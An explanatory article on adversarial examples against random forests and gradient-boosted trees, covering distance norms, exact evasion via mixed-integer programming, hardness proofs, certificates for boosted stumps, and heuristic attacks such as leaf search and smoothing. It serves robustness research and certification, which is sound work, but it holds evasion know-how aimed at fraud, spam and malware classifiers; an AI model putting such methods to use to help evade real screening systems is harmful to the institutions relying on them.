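# Are random forests and gradient-boosted trees as vulnerable to adversarial examples as neural networks?

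## What are tree ensembles, and what counts as an adversarial example for one?

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's features. The two main kinds are random forests, which average the trees' outputs, and gradient-boosted trees, which add them. Both suit data arranged in rows and columns, such as bank transactions or patient records. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that trees remain a prominent choice in health care and finance despite the rise of deep learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, add fraud and malware detection. They also report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a data-science contest site, used the boosting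 program XGBoost. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists credit risk and insurance underwriting among the applications.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, even though it classified the original correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, especially image classifiers. But people who send spam or file fraudulent credit applications have good reason to look for such alterations, whatever model does the screening. Trees also matter for theory because they differ enough from neural networks to test the best-known explanations of adversarial examples, which grew out of work on those networks.

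### Trees, forests and boosting

An input to a decision tree starts at the root node. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, and sends the input left if the feature is below the threshold and right otherwise. This continues until the input reaches a leaf, which has no further branches and holds an output value. A stump is a tree with one split and two leaves. Oblique trees test several features at a single node, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) note in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that ensembles seldom use them. Single-feature splits are the relevant case here.

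Training builds a tree greedily. At each node, the algorithm tries many pairs of feature and threshold, scores each pair by how well it separates the training examples, keeps the best, and moves on to the two new nodes. In ordinary training, the score depends only on the data as they are and doesn't account for the possibility that someone might alter them.

A random forest grows its trees independently. In Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), each tree trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the original training set and missing about a third of its examples. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random group of features. Each tree then votes for a class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. The Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' predicted probabilities.

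Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. Friedman (1999), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, starts from a constant score F and a loss function Ψ(y, F) that measures how badly the score F fits the true label y. In every round the procedure computes, for each training example i,

ỹᵢ = −∂Ψ(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) / ∂F(xᵢ),

fits a new tree to these numbers, chooses leaf values that lower the loss, and adds the tree to F, usually after multiplying it by a small shrinkage factor. With the squared-error loss (y − F)²/2, ỹᵢ is simply the residual yᵢ − F(xᵢ). For two classes labelled +1 and −1, Friedman uses log(1 + exp(−2yF)), which gives ỹᵢ = 2yᵢ / (1 + exp(2yᵢF(xᵢ))). That number is close to 2yᵢ where the model is badly wrong and close to zero where it is confidently right, so later trees concentrate on the mistakes. The sign of the final sum decides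 the class.

The word "gradient" is misleading for readers who know it from adversarial examples. The derivative in the boosting formula is with respect to F(xᵢ), the model's output at a training point, while the input xᵢ stays fixed. Training uses this derivative to determine which way to move the score. An attacker on a neural network instead uses ∂F/∂xⱼ, which measures how the score responds to a small change in input feature j. Boosting never needs that derivative. Friedman encountered it later in the same paper, when measuring how strongly each input variable influences the prediction. He observed that this measure "does not strictly exist" for the piecewise-constant functions that trees produce, and used a substitute.

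### Why the score moves in steps

Three stumps on two features are enough to show the shape of the function. Both features, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1. A positive total means "legitimate" and a negative total means "fraudulent".

- Stump A gives −1.0 if x₁ < 0.50 and +1.0 otherwise.
- Stump B gives −0.8 if x₂ < 0.40 and +0.8 otherwise.
- Stump C gives −0.5 if x₁ < 0.53 and +0.5 otherwise.

The thresholds cut the square into six boxes, with these totals:

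| | x₁ < 0.50 | 0.50 ≤ x₁ < 0.53 | x₁ ≥ 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ 0.40 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| x₂ < 0.40 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

All inputs inside a box give the same result for every comparison, so the total is constant there and its derivative in any direction is zero. On the edge between two boxes, the total jumps and has no derivative. Because the edges are lines with no area, the input gradient of a tree ensemble is zero "almost everywhere". For example, the input (0.49, 0.70) has a total of −0.7. Moving it to (0.495, 0.71) leaves the total unchanged, but raising x₁ by 0.01, to 0.50, changes the total to +1.3 and the classification from "fraudulent" to "legitimate".

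Deeper trees work the same way, except that the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, which is impossible in a sum of stumps. They also have far more edges. Chen and colleagues trained boosted models of 200 trees with a depth of 8 on images of handwritten digits. A tree of that depth can hold up to 255 comparisons, so the whole model can hold up to 51,000. The boxes in which the score is constant can be wide or extremely narrow, so we can't tell from the step-function shape alone how much room a typical input has before it reaches an edge.

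### The smallest change that flips a decision

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, set three conditions for x̃ to be an adversarial example for x: the two lie within a chosen maximum distance of each other, the ensemble labels x correctly, and it gives x̃ a different label. Kantchelian and colleagues leave the maximum open and look for the nearest input of all with a different label:

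minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′),

where c is the classifier and d a measure of distance. The minimum is the adversarial distance of x.

The answer depends on d. The four usual choices are the norms L0 (how many features change), L1 (the sum of the changes), L2 (their Euclidean length) and L-infinity (the largest single change). L0 favours changes to very few features, however large, whereas L-infinity favours small changes spread over many. The input (0.45, 0.36) in the example has a total of −2.3, and there are two economical ways to make it positive:

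| Norm | Raise x₁ by 0.08 | Raise x₁ by 0.05 and x₂ by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| L2 | 0.08 | 0.064 |
| L-infinity | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The smaller entry in each row is the adversarial distance in that row's norm. The nearest adversarial example changes one feature under L0 and L1, and both features under L2 and L-infinity. A model can therefore look robust in one norm and vulnerable in another.

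Many experiments fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Equivalently, it is the share that the model classifies correctly and whose adversarial distance exceeds ε. Robust test error is the remainder. The definition requires correctness because a model that gives every input the same answer is stable but useless. Under an L-infinity budget, every feature may move by up to ε at once. Chen and colleagues regard this as the natural choice for trees, since each split tests one feature, and whether an input can cross a threshold depends only on its distance from that threshold along that feature.

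### Distances need units

According to Friedman, trees use only the order of the values in each input variable. If someone stretches the scale of a feature and retrains, the thresholds stretch with it and the decisions stay the same, but distances change. Suppose x₁ in the example stands for payments of 0 to 1,000 euros, so that a change of 0.05 is 50 euros. Adding a single payment of 10,000 euros and rescaling to the new range turns the same 50 euros into 0.005. The model then looks ten times as fragile, although the attacker's task is no easier.

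Chen and colleagues scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1, which they note doesn't affect the model's performance. Scaling does affect what ε means, so the same value can represent different changes in different papers. On Chen and colleagues' digit images, ε = 0.3 is 30% of the way from black to white. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, also use a maximum of 0.3, but they scale each feature of their network-security data by its standard deviation, so 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations.

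Budgets are not comparable across datasets even when the scaling is stated. Gerlach and colleagues searched for the L-infinity budget at which attacks made an ordinary random forest lose about 10% of its accuracy. They found 0.06 for a German credit dataset and about 0.00015 for a fraud-detection dataset, a ratio of nearly 400.

Categorical features also make distance hard to measure. A common encoding turns occupations or countries into the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which places category 1 close to 2 and far from 9 even though the order is arbitrary. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge this distortion in their own data. With yes-or-no features, Kantchelian and colleagues note, L-infinity can't distinguish small changes from large ones because every possible change has size 1. Pixels can take any brightness, but an altered row of tabular data may be impossible, such as an applicant whose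 years of employment exceed her age. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents a tool that corrects for this by adding a penalty to the distance of implausible examples. Many distances in the literature lack this correction, so they describe the model's geometry better than what a fraudster could do.

### Attack bounds and certificates

Cascioli and colleagues define a search method as having three possible outcomes. It finds an adversarial example within a given distance, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Finding one gives an attack bound, since the adversarial distance can be no larger than the change found. A proof gives a certificate, which is a lower bound on the adversarial distance, while running out of time establishes nothing about it.

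If an attacker finds that raising x₁ by 0.08 flips the decision for the input (0.45, 0.36), the L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example is at most 0.08. A proof that no change of up to 0.04 per feature flips the decision shows that the distance is more than 0.04. The true distance is 0.05. Likewise, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because they may miss adversarial examples, and certificates give a lower bound.

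### Reasons to expect trees to be safer

Chen and colleagues mention the belief that trees might be more robust than neural networks because they are non-smooth and non-differentiable. Standard attacks on networks follow the input gradient, and a tree ensemble has none to follow. Its output is constant within each box of the input space, so the gradient there is zero no matter how near the edge is. Rajhans and Khawarev show that this can make an evaluation badly misleading. They attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing web addresses with 98.1% accuracy on unaltered inputs. One attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing features slightly and recording the change in loss. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy under ZOO was 98.0%, which made the model look almost immune. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered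 the average to 36.2%, using 150 queries to the model per input and budget compared with 980 for ZOO. These are single runs on 300 test inputs, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be noise. When gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples lie nearby, the condition is usually called gradient masking.

Voting can make a forest more accurate than its individual trees, because averaging cancels some of their mistakes when those mistakes are partly independent. On handwritten zip-code digits, Breiman found an error rate of about 20.6% for individual trees and 6.3% for the forest. He also proved that a forest's error is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s, the strength, is the average lead of the right class in the vote and ρ measures how strongly the trees' results correlate. This bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the population that supplied the training data,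 not to inputs an attacker chooses. Fooling one tree out of a hundred gains only one vote, but an attacker can look for a change that fools many trees at once. Boosted trees also have unequal votes, and in the example, stump A alone moves the total by 2.0.

The founding papers may also have encouraged the hope. Friedman called boosted trees "highly robust", and Breiman listed robustness to outliers and noise among the merits of forests. Both meant that messy data do little harm to the model's accuracy. This is partly because a tree's output depends on which side of a threshold a value falls, but not on how far beyond the threshold it lies. A small change that moves a value across a threshold can therefore change the output, which makes adversarial examples possible.

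Tree ensembles also matter for the theory of why adversarial examples exist. Kantchelian and colleagues found boosted trees easy to fool "despite their extreme non-linearity". One would not expect this from the linear explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It holds that adversarial examples arise because neural networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs, so many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output.

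## How is the nearest adversarial example to a tree ensemble computed exactly?

Kantchelian and colleagues call the search for the nearest input with a different label the optimal evasion problem. Suppose an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs to a score f, and the input x has a negative score. The task is then to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0,

and the inequality reverses if the score of x is positive. A random forest fits the same form once we subtract the cutoff, such as one half, from its average vote. The steps that leave an attacker without a useful gradient also reduce the problem to a finite number of candidates, and an algorithm can search those without missing any.

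### Why only finitely many inputs matter

If the trees in the ensemble apply K different thresholds to feature k, these divide the feature's range into K + 1 intervals. Changing x′ₖ within an interval doesn't change the score, so moving it further in than necessary only adds distance. We therefore only have to consider K + 1 values for the feature: the original one and the nearest edge of each of the other intervals.

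A test of the form xₖ < τ is false when xₖ equals τ, so an increase in xₖ can stop at the threshold to change the result, but a decrease has to end below it. This means there is no smallest sufficient decrease, only a limit. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by going past the threshold by 0.0001.

The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty features with ten thresholds each give 11³⁰ combinations, or about 10³¹, so checking them one by one is feasible only for the smallest models.

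### Why no algorithm is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the problem quickly for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Their proof starts from a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed assignment is easy to check and that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

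The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree with three levels, one for each of its variables. For example, the clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂" is false only when x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false, so only one path through its tree represents a false clause. If the problem has m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value +1.

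An assignment that makes every clause true gives a total of +m. If it makes k clauses false, the total is

(m − k) − km = m − k(m + 1),

which is −1 for k = 1 and lower for larger k. With 13 clauses, a single false clause contributes −13 and the other twelve contribute +12. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Anyone who could quickly find such an input for every ensemble could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

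The evasion problem is hard whichever norm we choose, because the argument doesn't use the distance d. Finding any input at all with a given decision is already NP-complete. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) shows a closely related result, that finding the input with the highest output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

These results concern the worst case, and the trees in the proof come from logic problems, not from training data. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles people train could still be easy to evade, and small ones certainly are. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave an algorithm for a single tree whose running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, so the algorithm measures the distance from x to the box of every leaf with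 a different label and keeps the smallest. For T trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the paper showed that an exact answer can be found in time proportional to the smaller of nᵀ and (2Tn)ᵈ. This bound is polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of features stays fixed, but it becomes exponential when both grow, and most ensembles in practical use have many of each.

### Writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program

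For general ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such programs is also NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers have become very good at it. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) cites an estimate that the computing effort for the same problems has fallen by a factor of 10¹¹.

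A small ensemble with two features, both between 0 and 1, is enough to show the translation. It has two trees:

- Tree A tests whether x₁ < 0.40. If so, it gives −2. If not, it tests whether x₂ < 0.75 and gives −1 if that is true and +2 if it is false.
- Tree B tests whether x₁ < 0.80. If not, it gives +2. If so, it tests whether x₂ < 0.20 and gives +1.5 if that is true and −1 if it is false.

The original input is (0.30, 0.60). Tree A gives −2 and tree B gives −1, so the total is −3.

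Each test gets a binary variable, which is 1 if the test is true for the altered input x′ and 0 otherwise. Here p₁ stands for x₁ < 0.40, p₂ for x₁ < 0.80, p₃ for x₂ < 0.20 and p₄ for x₂ < 0.75. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. The original input has (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) = (1, 1, 0, 1).

**Order.** Some combinations are impossible. A value below 0.40 is also below 0.80, so p₁ = 1 requires p₂ = 1. Two inequalities exclude the impossible cases:

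p₁ ≤ p₂ and p₃ ≤ p₄.

A feature with K thresholds in ascending order needs the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. Exactly K + 1 combinations of zeros and ones satisfy it, one for each interval.

**Leaves.** Each leaf also gets a variable, which has to be 1 if x′ ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the leaves of tree A with the values −2, −1 and +2, and ℓ₄, ℓ₅ and ℓ₆ the leaves of tree B with the values +1.5, −1 and +2. Since x′ reaches one leaf in each tree,

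ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ = 1 and ℓ₄ + ℓ₅ + ℓ₆ = 1.

The leaves must also agree with the tests. Every input passes through the root, so the root's test is true if and only if x′ ends up in a leaf on the "true" side:

p₁ = ℓ₁ and p₂ = ℓ₄ + ℓ₅.

An equation would be wrong further down the tree because x′ may never reach the node. Inequalities do the job there:

ℓ₂ ≤ p₄ ≤ 1 − ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − ℓ₅.

If x′ ends up in the second leaf of tree A, ℓ₂ = 1 and p₄ must be 1. If it ends up in the third leaf, p₄ must be 0. If it ends up in the first leaf, it never reached the test on x₂, so the inequality leaves p₄ free. Once every test variable is 0 or 1, these constraints leave only one possible leaf in each tree. Kantchelian and colleagues can therefore let the leaf variables be continuous between 0 and 1, which shortens the search because the solver only has to try whole values for the test variables.

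**Decision.** The score of x′ is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable. To flip the decision, it must not be negative:

−2ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + 2ℓ₃ + 1.5ℓ₄ − ℓ₅ + 2ℓ₆ ≥ 0.

**Distance.** The test variables record the interval of each feature, so they also determine how far it has to move. The original x₁ is below 0.40 and has left its interval if p₁ = 0. The original x₂ is between 0.20 and 0.75 and has left its interval if p₃ = 1 or p₄ = 0. The L0 distance is therefore

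(1 − p₁) + p₃ + (1 − p₄).

For the other norms, the size of each move matters. The first feature has to rise by 0.10 to reach 0.40 and by another 0.40 to reach 0.80. The second has to rise by 0.15 to reach 0.75 or fall by 0.40 to reach 0.20. If we ignore the tiny extra step below a threshold, this gives

|x₁′ − x₁| = 0.10(1 − p₁) + 0.40(1 − p₂),

|x₂′ − x₂| = 0.40p₃ + 0.15(1 − p₄).

Each weight is the extra distance from one interval to the next. The L1 distance is the sum of the two lines. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance so that the features' contributions can still be added, and the weights become differences between squared distances. The weights for x₁ are then 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.50² − 0.10² = 0.24. The L-infinity distance is the larger of the two lines, so the program needs one more continuous variable, b. It requires both lines to be at most b and minimises b.

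Further linear constraints can exclude inputs that make no sense. Suppose K yes-or-no features record a person's occupation, so exactly one of them is 1. If pᵢ is 1 when xᵢ < 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1 excludes inputs with no occupation or more than one.

### Solving the example

The two thresholds on each feature produce nine boxes, few enough to list with their totals:

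| | x₁ < 0.40 | 0.40 ≤ x₁ < 0.80 | x₁ ≥ 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ 0.75 | −3 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.20 ≤ x₂ < 0.75 | −3 (original) | −2 | +1 |
| x₂ < 0.20 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Changing x₂ alone never makes the total positive, but raising x₁ alone by 0.50, to 0.80, makes it +1, so the L0 distance is 1. Under L-infinity, it's better to change both features. Raising x₁ by 0.10 to 0.40 and x₂ by 0.15 to 0.75 also makes the total +1, and the larger change is only 0.15. Every other box with a positive total requires changing some feature by at least 0.40, so the L-infinity distance is 0.15.

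A realistic model has far too many boxes to list, so solvers use branch and bound, which we can follow on the L-infinity problem. The solver first lets the test variables take any value between 0 and 1. The result is an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve, and its minimum here is b = 0.10. That solution has p₄ = 1/3, which doesn't correspond to any input. But dropping a requirement can't raise the minimum, so the true distance is at least 0.10.

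The solver then splits the problem in two by fixing p₄. If p₄ = 1, so that x₂ stays below 0.75, the relaxed minimum rises to 0.20. If p₄ = 0, the relaxed minimum is 0.15, and the actual input (0.40, 0.75) achieves it. This proves that 0.15 is the overall minimum, because no input in the first branch can be closer than 0.20, and the solver can discard that branch without checking any of its inputs.

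A search stopped early still bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The best adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound (the attack bound), and the smallest relaxed minimum among the open branches gives a lower bound (the certificate). In the example, the certificate was already 0.10 before the first split.

### How large a model can exact search handle?

When an evaluation fixes the budget ε in advance, b becomes a constant, and the solver can stop at the first input that satisfies all the constraints. Gerlach and colleagues describe this version as potentially much easier than finding the minimum. They add that both versions are generally feasible for decision trees, though they take considerable computation, whereas exact verification of state-of-the-art neural networks is not feasible. The fixed-budget version is enough to approximate the minimum distance as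 closely as desired, by repeatedly halving the range of budgets in which the answer changes from no to yes.

Much of the recent progress on exact search comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is, for example, the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would have led to approval. Finding it is the same mathematical problem as finding the nearest adversarial example, usually with extra rules about which features a person can change. The program by Parmentier and Vidal has one binary variable for each level of each tree, which records whether x′ goes left or right there. For 100 trees of depth 5, that is 500 binary variables, compared with up to 3,100 if every test has its own. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the variables for the nodes and leaves then automatically take whole-number values.

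In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) replace the separate tests on a feature with a single whole number that identifies its interval. They use constraint programming, in which the solver repeatedly removes values that can't belong to any solution. On ten tabular datasets, they searched for the nearest counterfactual in L1 for random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. The median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets. Parmentier and Vidal's program took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. So the worst-case result doesn't prevent exact answers for forests of this size.

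These models are small, with at most 59 features after encoding. Exact search can take far longer on larger models, especially those trained to resist attack. Kantchelian and colleagues report that on one such boosted model with 1,000 trees, the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. Such models require faster methods that give only an attack bound or a certificate.

### Boosted stumps: an exact formula

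In one important case, no integer program is necessary. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, derive an exact and fast test for ensembles of stumps under an L-infinity budget. The score of T stumps is

F(x) = Σₜ (uₜ + vₜ · 1[x_{c(t)} ≥ τₜ]),

where c(t) is the feature that stump t tests, τₜ is its threshold, uₜ is its output below the threshold and vₜ is the jump at the threshold. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let y be the correct label, either +1 or −1. The model classifies x correctly if yF(x) > 0, so what matters is the lowest value of this product that an attacker can reach:

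G(x, y) = min yF(x + δ), over all δ with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every feature k.

Now group the stumps by feature, and let Fₖ be the sum of all stumps that test feature k. The score becomes

F(x + δ) = F₁(x₁ + δ₁) + F₂(x₂ + δ₂) + … + F_d(x_d + δ_d),

where each term depends on only one of the changes. The L-infinity budget also applies to each feature separately, so a change in one feature doesn't use up any of the room for the others. The attacker can therefore minimise each term independently, and the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima:

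G(x, y) = Σₖ min yFₖ(xₖ + δₖ), over |δₖ| ≤ ε.

Each of these is the minimum of a step function of one variable. The algorithm starts at xₖ − ε and moves up through the thresholds to xₖ + ε, adding the jump yvₜ to a running total at each threshold and keeping the lowest total. The slowest step is sorting the thresholds, which takes O(T log T) time. If G is positive, no allowed change can flip the decision. If G is zero or negative, the minimising changes together form an adversarial example. The share of test inputs with G ≤ 0 is therefore the exact robust test error.

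The three stumps from the introduction provide a check. The input (0.45, 0.36) had a total of −2.3 and the label "fraudulent", so y = −1 and yF(x) = 2.3. The two stumps on x₁ contribute 1.5, and the stump on x₂ contributes 0.8. With ε = 0.04, x₁ can't reach its first threshold at 0.50, but x₂ can reach 0.40, which changes its stump's contribution to −0.8. The worst score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the decision is safe. With ε = 0.05, x₁ can also reach 0.50, which lowers the combined contribution of its two stumps to −0.5. The worst score is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so the decision flips.

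The same formula gives the adversarial distance. As ε grows, G can change only when some feature comes within reach of another threshold, so only the T distances |τₜ − x_{c(t)}| need checking. In this example they are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08. Andriushchenko and Hein check them in ascending order and stop at the first one where the decision can flip, which is 0.05 here. This takes O(T² log T) time in the worst case.

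The derivation needs both of its assumptions. If the trees are deeper, a single tree can depend on several features, and the score no longer splits into one term per feature. Adding up each tree's worst case can overestimate the highest achievable score, because different trees may need incompatible inputs. In the two-tree example, a budget of 0.41 allows tree A to reach +2 if x₂ is at least 0.75, and tree B to reach +1.5 if x₂ is below 0.20. The sum is 3.5, but the highest total for any single input within the budget is 1. For deeper trees, such a sum can still provide a certificate, but not always the exact distance.

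The difficulty of the analysis depends just as much on the norm. *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that stumps are also easy to analyse under L0. For each feature, the algorithm finds the largest drop in yF that changing it alone can cause. An attacker who may change three features picks the three with the largest drops.

Under L1, L2 and every other Lp norm with finite p above zero, the problem for stumps becomes NP-complete. Wang and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items has a total value of at least D and a total weight of at most C. Each item becomes a feature with a single stump. The score starts at D, and moving a feature across its threshold lowers the score by the item's value and uses up the item's weight from a shared budget of C. The decision can therefore be flipped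 within the budget exactly when such a set of items exists. L-infinity limits each feature's change separately, so there is no shared budget.

Restricting the shape of the ensemble doesn't necessarily help with these norms. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) studies "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be far apart. Verifying a large-spread ensemble of boosted trees is still NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2.

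## How are ensembles too large for exact search attacked or certified?

Exact search is impractical for many ensembles of ordinary size. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) timed the mixed-integer program on boosted models with up to hundreds of trees. Finding the nearest adversarial example under L-infinity took an average of 375 seconds per handwritten-digit image and 52 minutes per particle-physics record. A test set of 1,000 such records would take more than a month. Faster methods only bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Attacks give an upper bound, and certificates give a lower bound.

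### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues supplement their exact program with a greedy attack for the L0 norm. In each round, the algorithm makes the single feature change that moves the score furthest towards the cutoff. It stops when the decision flips.

Finding the best change by testing every candidate is slow, because each threshold in the model adds a candidate value for some feature, and each candidate has to pass through every tree. A model of 1,000 trees with 15 splits each has up to 15,000 candidates, so each round takes up to 15 million tree evaluations.

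Kantchelian and colleagues use a technique they call symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree only once. At each node, the algorithm follows every branch the input could take if one feature changed, and it abandons any branch that would require changing a second. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature changed, the range its new value must fall in, and the resulting change in the tree's output. Summing these records across the trees gives the effect of every possible single-feature change. For a model with S splits, the time per round of the attack grows roughly as S log S, so the number of trees does not multiply the work. They used the method to produce more than 11 million adversarial examples while training one model.

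The greedy rule can miss the smallest set of changes. If the score improves only when two features change together, neither change helps on its own. The attack also ignores how far each feature moves, so it is of little use for the other norms.

### Searching with labels alone

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues proposed an attack that uses a form of gradient descent but needs only the model's predicted labels. For each direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original input to the first point in that direction where the label changes. The algorithm can compute g(θ) by binary search, checking the label at each step. It then changes the direction slightly, measures g again, and moves towards directions with a smaller g. Gradient descent can work here because g(θ) often changes gradually with θ, even though the model's output changes in jumps.

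The two-tree example from the previous section shows this. The input (0.30, 0.60) is at L-infinity distance 0.15 from the nearest adversarial example, (0.40, 0.75). Along a direction in which x₂ rises by s for each unit that x₁ rises, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is 0.15/s for s between 0.3 and 1. This distance falls from 0.30 at s = 0.5 to 0.20 at s = 0.75 and 0.15 at s = 1, so gradually improving the direction leads to the true minimum.

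A search that starts by lowering x₂ instead finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.40, just below x₂ = 0.20, and gets stuck there. To reach the better solution, it would have to turn through directions in which the distance is 0.50. The boundary of a large ensemble has far more corners of this kind. The search also needs many queries. SignOPT, a later version of the attack, uses about 200 per step, according to Zhang and colleagues.

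### Searching combinations of leaves

Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the trees and search over leaves instead of directions. Every input ends up in one leaf of each tree. Together these leaves, which they call a leaf tuple, determine the score and the box of inputs that reach them. The attack starts from any adversarial example, even a distant one. At each step it replaces one tree's leaf with the one that brings the box closest to the original input while keeping the label wrong. It stops when no such replacement brings the box closer.

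In the two-tree example, suppose the attack starts in the box where x₁ ≥ 0.80 and x₂ ≥ 0.75, at a distance of 0.50. Replacing tree B's leaf lets x₁ fall back to 0.40, so the attack reaches the exact minimum distance of 0.15 in one step. But if it starts with x₁ ≥ 0.80 and x₂ between 0.20 and 0.75, its best step leads to the solution at distance 0.40, where it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the attack from 20 random starting points and add random changes to help it escape such solutions.

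Replacing a leaf can change several features at once, because the path to a leaf usually tests several. In a test on boosted models for handwritten digits, the leaf search found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 0.108, compared with 0.229 for a version that changed one feature at a time. A more thorough search over leaves reached 0.081 but took almost 23 times as long.

The search is fast because it ignores most of the trees. Only a tree whose leaf boundary stops the current example from moving closer to the original can offer an improvement. On the digit model, each step considers about 368 alternatives on average, which takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the whole model once.

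Zhang and colleagues compared the average L-infinity distance that different attacks found on ordinary boosted models:

| Dataset | SignOPT | HSJA | Cube | Leaf search | Exact minimum | Time: leaf search | Time: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
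| Handwritten digits | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |

HSJA is another attack that uses only labels. Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, moves a few randomly chosen features as far as the budget allows and keeps the change if it lowers the score of the correct class. The averages cover up to 500 test inputs, or 50 for the slow exact searches on the last two datasets.

SignOPT's distance on the digit model is about 14 times the true minimum, so relying on it would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Even the leaf search overestimates the distance on this model by a factor of two. It comes closer on random forests, where its average L2 distance was at most 7% above the exact minimum on eight datasets. But Gerlach and colleagues report inconsistent preliminary results with this heuristic and used exact search for their own measurements.

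### Replacing the steps with slopes

Another approach is to give the trees a gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace the yes-or-no answer to the test xⱼ > v with a number between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xⱼ − v) / (τσⱼ))),

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature and τ, the temperature, controls how gradual the transition is. The input then no longer follows a single path. Each leaf gets a weight, the product of the q or 1 − q values along its path, and the tree returns the weighted sum of its leaf values. This function has a gradient, so ordinary gradient descent can search it for adversarial examples.

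A lower temperature τ makes the smooth model a closer copy of the original, but can leave too little slope for a search. Take an input half a standard deviation above a threshold. With τ = 1, q is only 0.62, although the real test is true, so the smooth model copies the original poorly. With τ = 0.1, q is 0.993 and the slope is still about 0.07 per standard deviation. With τ = 0.01, the copy is nearly perfect, but the slope is about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to guide a search. Castiglione and colleagues also add random noise to one feature at a time, because the smoothed surface still has large flat areas. To save time, they can estimate the gradient from one randomly chosen path per tree instead of all paths.

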